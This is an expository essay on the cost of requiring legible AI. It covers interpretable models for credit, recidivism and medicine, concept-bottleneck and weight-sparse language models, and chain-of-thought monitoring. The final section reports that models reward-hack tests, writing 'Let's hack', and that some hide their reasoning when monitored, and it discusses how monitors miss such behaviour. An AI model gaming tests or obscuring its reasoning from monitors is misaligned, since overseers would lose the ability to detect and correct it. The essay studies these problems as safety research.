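A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. A program called CORELS produced this list from records in Broward County, Florida:

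1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The hospital's dosing model, with its separate curves, is an additive model. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of columns, and a reader can inspect each of these terms as a coloured map.

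The hard part is finding a short model that is also accurate. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take a laptop impractically long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

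*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and reports that methods designed to produce very compact models take significantly longer to train. For sorting cases into two categories, no method was consistently best, and the measurable features of a data set were little help in choosing one. A developer may therefore have to try several methods before concluding that interpretable models won't work.

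### Why a simple model is often available

Rudin's explanation for premise 3 is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The set contains every model whose error is within a small margin, ε, of the lowest error:

Rashomon set = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

When many models fit the data about equally well, the set of accurate models is large and probably contains a simple one. Suppose that one model in a thousand is accurate enough and that 5,000 of the candidates are rule lists short enough to read. If short lists are as likely to be accurate as other models, the chance that none of the 5,000 is accurate enough is about 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent.

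That assumption has some support for tabular data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) calculates the share of accurate models among decision trees and linear models of different sizes on 19 data sets. The share fell as the models became more complex. But the assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for every problem, because an outcome might depend on a combination of facts that no short list can express.

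Simple models compete better when outcomes are noisy. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 60 of them are arrested again. No model that uses only those records can be right about more than 60 of the prisoners, and a model that always predicts arrest already achieves that. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* argues that developers who suspect noise in their data can expect simpler models to perform well, even if they don't know how much noise there is.

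The columns also need to be meaningful. In a credit file, somebody has already summarised years of borrowing in quantities, such as the number of late payments, that a short rule can use directly.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests comparing the accuracy of many different machine learning methods on a data set. If they are about equally accurate, the Rashomon set may well be large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model. A regulator could ask for this comparison whenever a developer claims that only an opaque model will do.

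### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

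The team nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. A less accurate program had learned a set of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had got wrong.

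Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which recorded 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, and trained an additive model that included some terms for pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 and 0.849 of two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The asthma pattern appeared again as a term that an expert could delete or redraw. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The original researchers had not noticed either pattern.

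An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, since asthmatics in the test records also died less often. Correcting the asthma term might even lower the model's test score while making the model safer to use. This is good evidence that testing an opaque system can miss dangerous behaviour, at least when the test data come from the same hospitals as the training data.

Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Their additive model, trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 facts about each, almost exactly matched the best opaque method. It had 4,456 terms, far too many for a doctor to study one by one. A doctor could still see which terms contributed most to a particular patient's risk, so the model is legible in much the same way as the decision tree with a million branches.

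### COMPAS and the FICO challenge

Rudin reports that the three-rule list and COMPAS are similarly accurate in Broward County. The list is free and needs only a person's age, sex and number of prior offences. On this evidence, courts have little reason to pay for COMPAS.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the legibility tax, which is measured against the best opaque alternative. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it, so the result shows that a secret model had no advantage over a public one. Her more relevant evidence is that interpretable machine learning methods predict recidivism about as accurately as standard ones, across many types of crime and definitions of reoffending.

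In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), an American credit-scoring company, ran a public challenge using about 10,000 homeowners' applications for credit, with 23 facts about each. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Her team entered an additive model instead, and FICO gave it a special award.

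*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a part of the model that uses an outside agency's rating of the applicant. It adds risk points for each of four thresholds (64, 71, 76 and 81) that the rating is below, then subtracts a constant of 1.094. An applicant rated 33 is below all four and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799. An applicant rated 72 is below only the last two and gets 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269. The model can't assign negative points at any threshold, so a better rating never increases the risk.

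Rudin says that interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on the FICO data. Lenders may still prefer opaque models for commercial reasons. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original account of its entry, acknowledges that an interpretable model is not usually desirable from a business perspective. If customers can copy a model onto a sheet of paper, the developer will struggle to charge them for each prediction.

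### Measured losses

Rudin has spent much of her career building interpretable models, so tests by other researchers are a useful check. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared opaque and interpretable models on two tasks, predicting which Portuguese students would fail and predicting which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

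The best opaque model was about one percentage point more accurate overall than the best interpretable one on each task. The researchers also assumed that officials could help or inspect only the quarter of students or houses that a model ranked highest, and measured the share of these selections that were correct. The two models did equally well on students, but on houses the opaque model's selections were correct 85 per cent of the time and the interpretable model's 78 per cent. Assessors using the interpretable model would therefore inspect 70 more wrongly selected houses in every 1,000.

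Newer studies also give mixed results. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapts an opaque model for tabular data so that each prediction is a weighted combination of known cases. *XNNTab* (2025) uses seven data sets to test a neural network designed to have readable internal features. It measures performance with macro F1, which gives each category equal weight.

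| Task | Measure | Best interpretable model | Best opaque model shown | Loss from legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths (Caruana and colleagues) | AUC | 0.858 | 0.849 | None |
| Return to hospital (Caruana and colleagues) | AUC | 0.7833 | 0.7835 | 0.0002 |
| Failing students (Bell and colleagues) | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Expensive houses (Bell and colleagues) | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
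| Expensive houses, top quarter (Bell and colleagues) | Share correct | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 55 data sets (*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models*) | Mean accuracy | 82.88% | 83.33% | 0.45 points |
| Worst of seven data sets for the new network (*XNNTab*) | Macro F1 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 0.064 |

Interpretable models usually perform only slightly worse than opaque ones, but a regulator can't assume this. In the *XNNTab* tests, an opaque method had the best score on six of the seven data sets. Older interpretable models sometimes did much worse than the new network. On one data set, the best opaque method scored 0.638, a decision tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than interpretable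 models, though the difference was limited.

Some of the new models are also less legible than a scoring system. The model tested on 55 data sets shows which known cases influenced a prediction and by how much, but a neural network determines which cases count as similar. A loan officer could see that the model compared an applicant with 12 earlier borrowers, but not why those borrowers counted as similar. The designers of both new models ran the tests themselves, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* warns that such comparisons can unintentionally favour the designers' own method.

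A test on fixed data can also overstate how much performance is lost by requiring legibility. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these led to significant improvements, so legibility resulted in a better model.

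Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the models, with 168 participants who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Participants predicted a model's output as well with opaque models as with interpretable ones, and found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the question at the top was the most important, whether or not it was. Each person tried each task only once per model, so this is a limited test of understanding. But the results, like those of the apartment-price experiments, suggest that a model from an approved list may not be legible to its users.

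### London's objection

The philosopher Alex John London argues against a general requirement for interpretable models in medicine. Doctors know much less about the causes they deal with than bridge engineers do. They often use treatments, such as anaesthetics, without knowing how they work. They have also done harm by trusting plausible explanations. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would prevent the disease from returning. Clinical trials later showed this was false.

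London concludes that, where knowledge of causes is very incomplete, evidence that a method works should count for more than an explanation of how it works. In a hypothetical case where an opaque program detects 90 per cent of tumours and a legible one detects 88 per cent, choosing the legible one would mean missing 200 more of every 10,000 tumours. He recommends that regulators approve a system only for the specific tasks on which researchers have validated its accuracy, and that trials compare it with standard care before hospitals adopt it.

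London also interprets the asthma case differently. The networks' prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and the mistake would have been using it to decide who needed that care. He thinks developers should prevent such mistakes by working out which decisions their data can support. He adds that a readable model may encourage doctors to treat its correlations as causes, as in the flu vaccination example.

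London is right about what the mistake would have been, but the researchers discovered it by reading the rules. A trial of the networks might have revealed it only after hospitals had sent some asthmatics home. The researchers found the problem without anyone using the rules to treat patients, so the case supports building a legible model from the same data as a check, but it doesn't show that the deployed model must be legible.

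Rudin's proposal largely avoids London's objection, because it excludes opaque models only where doing so would not reduce accuracy for patients. A full legibility requirement would also exclude opaque models that were demonstrably better, so London's objection to it is serious. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

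### Images and free text

Rudin makes her strongest claim about accuracy only for data with meaningful columns. A photograph can be treated as a table with a column for each pixel's brightness, but a single pixel means almost nothing. If a bird moves slightly to the left, many of the values change, though the picture still shows the same bird. A rule about one pixel would therefore be easy to read but useless for recognising birds. Neural networks succeed on images by constructing their own intermediate features, which people find hard to read. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and sound than for data with meaningful columns.

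She still thinks developers can make image models partly interpretable. Her group has built networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities to choose a species. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A reader can see which parts the network matched but may not know why two patches count as alike, because the network learned its own measure of similarity.

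Even a display of the matching parts could help in medicine. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of X-ray machine. Such a display might have drawn a radiologist's attention to the word.

Free text has a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. "No sign of kidney disease" and "sign of kidney disease" differ by one word but call for different doses. If the hospital's dosing software uses columns for age and kidney function, the evidence from tables suggests that a legible model would be only slightly less accurate. That evidence is almost no help in predicting the loss of accuracy for software that uses doctors' notes, so the hospital would need results from language models built to be interpretable.

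## Language models built to be interpretable

The hospital's dosing software could avoid much of the difficulty of free text by turning each doctor's note into a few columns that people understand and choosing the dose from those columns alone. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced neural networks that work this way and called them concept bottleneck models.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck works in two stages. A neural network reads the input x and scores it on a list of concepts, c, that people chose in advance. A second, simpler model then predicts the answer y from those scores:

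x → c → y

Suppose the hospital's list includes weak kidneys, recent bleeding and an interacting drug, and the second stage starts at 5 mg and subtracts 2 mg times the score for weak kidneys. A note containing "no sign of kidney disease" should score 0 for weak kidneys. If the network wrongly scores it 0.75, the software recommends 3.5 mg. The pharmacist can see the wrong score, change it to 0 and get 5 mg.

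To train such a model, the hospital needs a label for every concept in every note, as well as the right dose for each note. Training then penalises errors in both the concepts and the dose.

The second stage can't use anything the list leaves out. Gao and colleagues report in their survey of interpretable language models that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason. Hybrid designs recover some of that accuracy by adding a side channel for information the list doesn't name, but the reader no longer sees everything that affected the answer.

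A concept can also carry more than its label suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. A concept labelled "sports" might also contain information about gender. In the hospital, the score for weak kidneys might rise whenever a note mentions the kidney ward. The pharmacist would see how much the score changed the dose, but couldn't tell from the label that the mention of the ward had helped raise the score.

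A short list may be enough for dosing a blood thinner, since a few facts about the patient largely determine the dose. A general-purpose language model needs a far longer list because it writes about subjects as different as tax law and fishing.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs built such a list for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made it. The researchers work for Guide Labs, which sells the system, so their favourable results need independent confirmation.

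Nobody could label more than a trillion tokens by hand, so software did nearly all the work:

1. An existing language model read 44 million short passages and tagged each with phrases describing its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that a language model judged incoherent. The language model named the remaining clusters, and further rounds of merging removed near-duplicates.
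3. A smaller model learned to recognise the resulting concepts and labelled the whole training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens.

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the researchers also had people check the concepts. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts and tried to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of their responses and a jumble in 17 per cent. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less.

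This is decent evidence that the names make sense, though the study covered only 0.3 per cent of the library. Matching names to passages was harder. When the smaller model labelled passages it had not seen in training, a language model gave the labels an average relevance rating of 2.94 out of 5.

### How one score splits into concepts

Steerling-8B fills in text a block at a time, as DiffusionGemma does. For each position, the transformer's last layer produces a list of numbers, h. A language model normally has another list, W, for each token it could write. It calculates the token's score by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in W and adding up the products. Tokens with higher scores are more probable.

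Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The part k comes from the named concepts. Each concept has a fixed list of numbers, which the model multiplies by a strength between 0 and 1. It then adds the scaled lists together to get k. The model computes u the same way from about 101,000 unnamed concepts that it learned during training. The remainder, ε, is whatever the concepts don't cover.

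Since a score involves only multiplication and addition, it splits in the same way:

score = k·W + u·W + ε·W

Suppose the model is completing a sentence about a patient with weak kidneys, and one possible next token is "halve". In this invented example, each list has only two numbers, and W for "halve" is (1, 2).

| Part | Strength | Concept's list | Share of h | Points towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
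| Kidney disease | 0.9 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 |
| Drug dosage | 0.5 | (1, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Remainder | | | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Total | | | (2.8, 1.6) | 6.0 |

The named concepts supply 4.5 of the 6 points. If an engineer removed the kidney concept from this layer, the score for "halve" would fall to 2.4.

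The sum is always exact, even for nonsensical concepts, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over. Training therefore has to stop the model from putting everything into the remainder. Guide Labs randomly drops parts of the remainder during training and trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the size of the scores in Steerling-8B. That figure includes the unnamed concepts. In the example above, the same measure would give 95 per cent, although only 75 per cent comes from named concepts. A regulator would need the figure for named concepts alone.

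Another way to check a concept is to add more of its list of numbers to the model's activations. If the model uses that list, it should then write about the concept. The researchers tried this with 72 concepts after the main training run, and a language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2. The additions put more of the concept into the text than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 compared with 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 compared with 1.59). About a third of less common concepts never became active, however much the researchers added. They attribute this to the lack of such additions during training, and they included a phase of them in a later training run.

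Even if every name were accurate, most of the model would be opaque. The concept layer holds about 4 per cent of the weights and comes after the whole transformer. A pharmacist could see that the model treated a note as being about kidney disease, but not how it reached that result or whether it would detect kidney disease in the next note. Counting the concept scores as readable would hardly reduce the model's opaque serial depth, since almost all the computation happens before them. Madsen and colleagues promise answers to particular questions about an output and do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

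### What the concept layer costs

To measure any loss in performance from the concept layer, Guide Labs trained ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, each with and without the layer. It trained four to six sizes of model in each of these four families at each of four computing budgets, which spanned about a thousandfold range.

They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. For each family they then fitted a curve to the lowest loss, L, achievable with computing power C:

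L = a × C^α

The exponent α determines how fast the loss falls.

| Model family | Exponent α | Fall in loss from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.060 | 12.9% |
| Ordinary, with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% |

The concept layer shifts the exponent by 0.010 in ordinary models and 0.019 in diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a small offset that does not grow with scale. Loss falls faster with scale in models with the concept layer, but they think this is partly an artefact. They used the same library at every size, so the concept layer takes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million weights, which hurts the smallest models' performance.

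These results are evidence against a growing penalty within the range tested. However, an exponent describes only how quickly the loss falls, not how far apart two models are at a given budget. The fits also leave it uncertain what happens at much larger scales. For diffusion models with concepts, the 90 per cent interval for the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data is 0.14 to 2.47. For those without concepts, it is 1.95 to 2.84, so the two intervals overlap.

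The researchers tested their fits to the smaller models by predicting Steerling-8B's loss. They predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly close, but the model did worse than predicted, and the test covers only the version with concepts.

The comparison is also between two diffusion models, so it doesn't measure how much performance was lost by choosing diffusion. Guide Labs made that choice partly for interpretability. A diffusion model learns by filling in text with some tokens masked, so an engineer can mask a word in the prompt and measure its influence without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. But masking caused trouble in the main training run. As the share of masked tokens rose past half, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall, and it eventually dropped about a quarter below its peak. A short trial of further training with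 lighter masking and better data raised the score from 0.298 to 0.416.

A strict bottleneck might make a model less capable. When researchers removed the remainder in a small-scale experiment and forced everything through the concepts, capability fell so much that they decided to restore the remainder.

On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average performance of openly available models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This is a good result for a new design, but it doesn't measure the legibility tax, because the other models also differ in data and architecture. The whole shortfall might come from using less computing power, or good training data might be hiding a larger tax. To measure the tax, Guide Labs would have to train an otherwise identical model without the concept layer.

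### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried to make the layers underneath readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. (Leo Gao is not the Gao cited for the survey.) A weight of zero is a missing connection, so each neuron has only a few connections. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

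After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each layer's weight matrices and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and usually reduces the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

The models learned only to write Python, a programming language. The researchers devised 20 simple tasks, in each of which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for a circuit, which is a small set of connected parts that can do the job:

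1. Attach a switch to every node, meaning a neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers between layers.
2. Train the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while the model still performs the task to a set standard. The usual standard corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.
3. Hold each switched-off node at its average value, so that it can no longer respond to the input.
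4. As a check, switch off only the circuit and leave everything else running. If the circuit matters, the model should now fail.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, and the model writes the matching mark. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss.

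A circuit for closing brackets is the best evidence that people can predict a network's behavior by reading it. In Python, a list opens with one square bracket and a list inside another list opens with two, so the model must determine how many to close. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One opening bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, so the model closes one bracket. Two in 10 tokens give 0.2, so it closes two. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which predicts that the model will wrongly close only one. The researchers tested the complete model on long lists, and it made this mistake. They also caused errors by putting stray opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake with long lists.

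People read a design and correctly predicted a failure in conditions nobody had tested. The argument for a legibility requirement needs successes like this one, but so far this one covers only how a very small model handles brackets.

### Doubts about the circuits

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, which took about a day each. The bracket circuit was already less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. In a comment on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), the forum post announcing the paper, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's goals and principles. Those circuits presumably involve far more than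 two neurons.

A more basic doubt is whether the circuits are faithful. The switches find a small set of parts that can do the task while every other part is held at its average value, but the complete model may do the task differently when all its parts are running. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this test is imperfect. A stricter test replaces a node's value with values it takes on other text, and their circuits did much worse on it in early trials. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results and presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations.

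The bracket experiment partly resolves this doubt, because the predicted failures appeared in the complete model. An inspector could require the same test for any circuit, which is to predict a mistake from the circuit and then check whether the complete model makes it.

She would also have to specify how developers extract their circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) makes this point. Its main models learn to suggest steps in mathematical proofs and have about 416 million weights, up to 90 per cent of which are zero. Even the sparsest model has about 42 million nonzero weights.

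*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time, without first choosing a task, and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. In Lipton's terms, the sparse models are more decomposable but still not simulatable, because a reader who understood each of 42 million weights would still have to work out what they do together.

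### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, which is a legibility tax of 9,900 to 99,900 per cent. Leike thought a hundredfold cost, the low end of this range, might be tolerable in work that faces no competition.

Much of the waste comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits designed for block multiplication, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to recover some of the lost speed, but they argue that even a purpose-built chip could not recover all of it, because it would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately.

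Making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its ability and its legibility. But OpenAI's researchers could not keep models legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this problem as unsolved.

The paper suggests building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and studying them for patterns that might also occur in larger, ordinary models. The researchers don't propose selling the sparse models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train an interpretable model from scratch a downside, which his team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

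The researchers also tried linking the two kinds of model directly, by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one with translators that convert each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. With more work, a sparse partner trained on one important behaviour, such as deception, might provide evidence for an assurance case. But the deployed model would remain opaque, so this would not satisfy a legibility requirement.

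### Other designs

Gao and colleagues sort interpretable language models into five families. One includes concept bottlenecks, and another includes sparse networks. A third uses operations with a clear mathematical meaning, as additive models do for tabular data. A fourth keeps different kinds of information separate, and the fifth divides the work among separate modules. The table gives four examples from the survey.

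| Design | What a reader can see | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack models | Several fixed meanings for each word, and how much each one adds to a prediction | A neural network decides how much weight each meaning gets |
| Codebook features | Which few entries from a learned list stand in for the activations | Researchers have tested it only on fairly small models and a few tasks |
| Mixtures of experts | Which modules handled an input | Each module is itself a neural network, and directing inputs to modules complicates training |
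| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | A curve for each connection, which a person can plot | Training is slow and unstable, and larger versions perform worse than standard networks |

Mixtures of experts are common in large commercial models because using only a few modules for each token saves computing power. Many of today's opaque systems would therefore pass unchanged under a rule that accepted visible modules as legible. The pharmacist learns very little from knowing that module 14 handled a patient's note unless somebody has established what that module does.

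## Written reasoning as a substitute for legible structure

A developer can also leave the transformer unreadable and offer its chain of thought for inspection. This could satisfy a legibility requirement, which can be met with either readable reasoning or readable structure. It should also cost far less than a sparse model, because developers already train models to write out their reasoning to get better answers.

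Unlike the kidney curve, a chain of thought covers only one patient, so it protects people only if somebody reads it each time, before the hospital acts on the dose. In practice the reader is a monitor, usually a second language model that searches the text for signs of trouble. Korbak and colleagues suggest that when the monitor finds some, the software could block the answer, replace it with a safer one or send the case for closer review.

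In an assurance case built this way, the claim would be that a monitor would catch a dangerous recommendation in time, not that the model would never make one. The monitor is usually opaque too, so the case would need evidence of how often it misses a dangerous recommendation.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's important reasoning to appear in its text. The first, which they call necessity, is that a standard transformer has to use its text as working memory on a long problem, much as a person multiplying large numbers writes down partial results. People can normally read this text, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

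The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write down things they could have worked out silently. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Nothing forces them to write such things down, so a change in training could end the habit. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) also reports that some recent models are better than their predecessors at deliberately obscuring their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it.

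A clean text is stronger evidence of safety when the model needs to write out its reasoning than when it does so only out of habit. Suppose a model misbehaves dangerously in one task in 100, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the misbehaviour is so difficult that signs of it appear in the text 99 per cent of the time, a clean text lowers the chance of misbehaviour from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. If signs appear only out of habit, 60 per cent of the time, a clean text lowers it to about 1 in 250. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring can catch some misbehaviour when the model doesn't need to write, but they say that monitoring is not strong evidence of safety in that case.

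An assurance case therefore has to rely mainly on necessity, and it must establish three things:

1. The harm requires long reasoning.
2. The model can't do that reasoning without writing.
3. The text reveals the part of the reasoning that matters.

Korbak and colleagues think the first is likely for many of the worst harms, such as sabotage that requires planning ahead and avoiding detection, but call it an open question. Engineers can test the second by making the model answer immediately and checking that it fails. They would have to repeat the test for every new model, because newer models may be able to do more tasks without writing, as Davies and Bearman note GPT-6 Astra can.

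The third is the weakest. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model to diagnose thyroid disease from up to 22 facts about each patient. They focused on cases where the model almost never reached the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, then deleted one fact at a time and counted how many right answers the model lost. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of its right answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 per cent. The chains of thought almost never cited either fact as a reason.

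The patient's sex and the fact about thyroxine apparently affected the model's answer mostly while it was writing its reasoning, although the reasoning didn't mention them. To check whether the model had instead added such facts silently at the end, the researchers took reasoning it had written without each fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model settled on its answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for thyroxine.

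Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when a model needs many consecutive steps that are mainly about the thing being monitored. They think earlier experiments in which monitoring worked almost perfectly met this condition. Their own tests used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights, so the results don't show how often monitors would miss a dangerous plan. But the necessity argument now looks much stronger for long plans than for biases that slightly change a judgement.

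A language model may need few written steps, or none, to choose a dose or score a loan application, and bias is one of the main worries in such decisions. Written reasoning therefore gives the least assurance for decisions in medicine, credit and criminal justice where interpretable models for tabular data are already a good alternative. It gives more assurance when a model spends hours on a software project, for which nobody has a competitive interpretable model.

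### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The company built 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 environments.

| Kind of evaluation | What the researchers do | What the monitor must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint | Whether the change affected the model's behaviour |
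| Process | Choose problems with few valid solutions, which experts list in advance | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Choose tasks where they can reliably check a property of the output, such as whether code cheats a test | Whether the output has that property |

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. In its basic form, which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, also use, the score is their product:

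g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it leaves nothing alone. One that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need a correction, because the model would sometimes have behaved the same way without the intervention. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) gives the full formula. To apply it to the dosing software, suppose the hospital runs 1,000 patients' notes twice, once with an added remark that a senior doctor favours 5 mg. The model recommends 5 mg for 400 patients with the remark and for 100 without it.

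1. The remark accounts for at least 300 of the 400 recommendations, a share of (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75.
2. The monitor flags the remark's influence in 240 of the 400, a rate of 0.6. Dividing by 0.75 gives a corrected true positive rate of 0.8. (The formula caps this rate at 1.)
3. In the other 600 cases with the remark, the monitor correctly raises no flag in 486, a rate of 0.81. It raises none in the 1,000 cases without the remark, a rate of 1.
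4. The formula combines these two rates as √(0.81 × 1) = 0.9.
5. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Nobody can tell which 300 recommendations the remark caused. The score therefore measures how informative the model's reasoning is in general, and can't be used to certify that the remark didn't influence a particular patient's dose.

OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they could read a model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and final answers. Stronger monitors generally did better, and in a test on o4-mini, giving the monitor more computing power helped more when it could read the reasoning. But monitorability was very low in a test of whether a model's reasoning revealed that it was trying to please the user.

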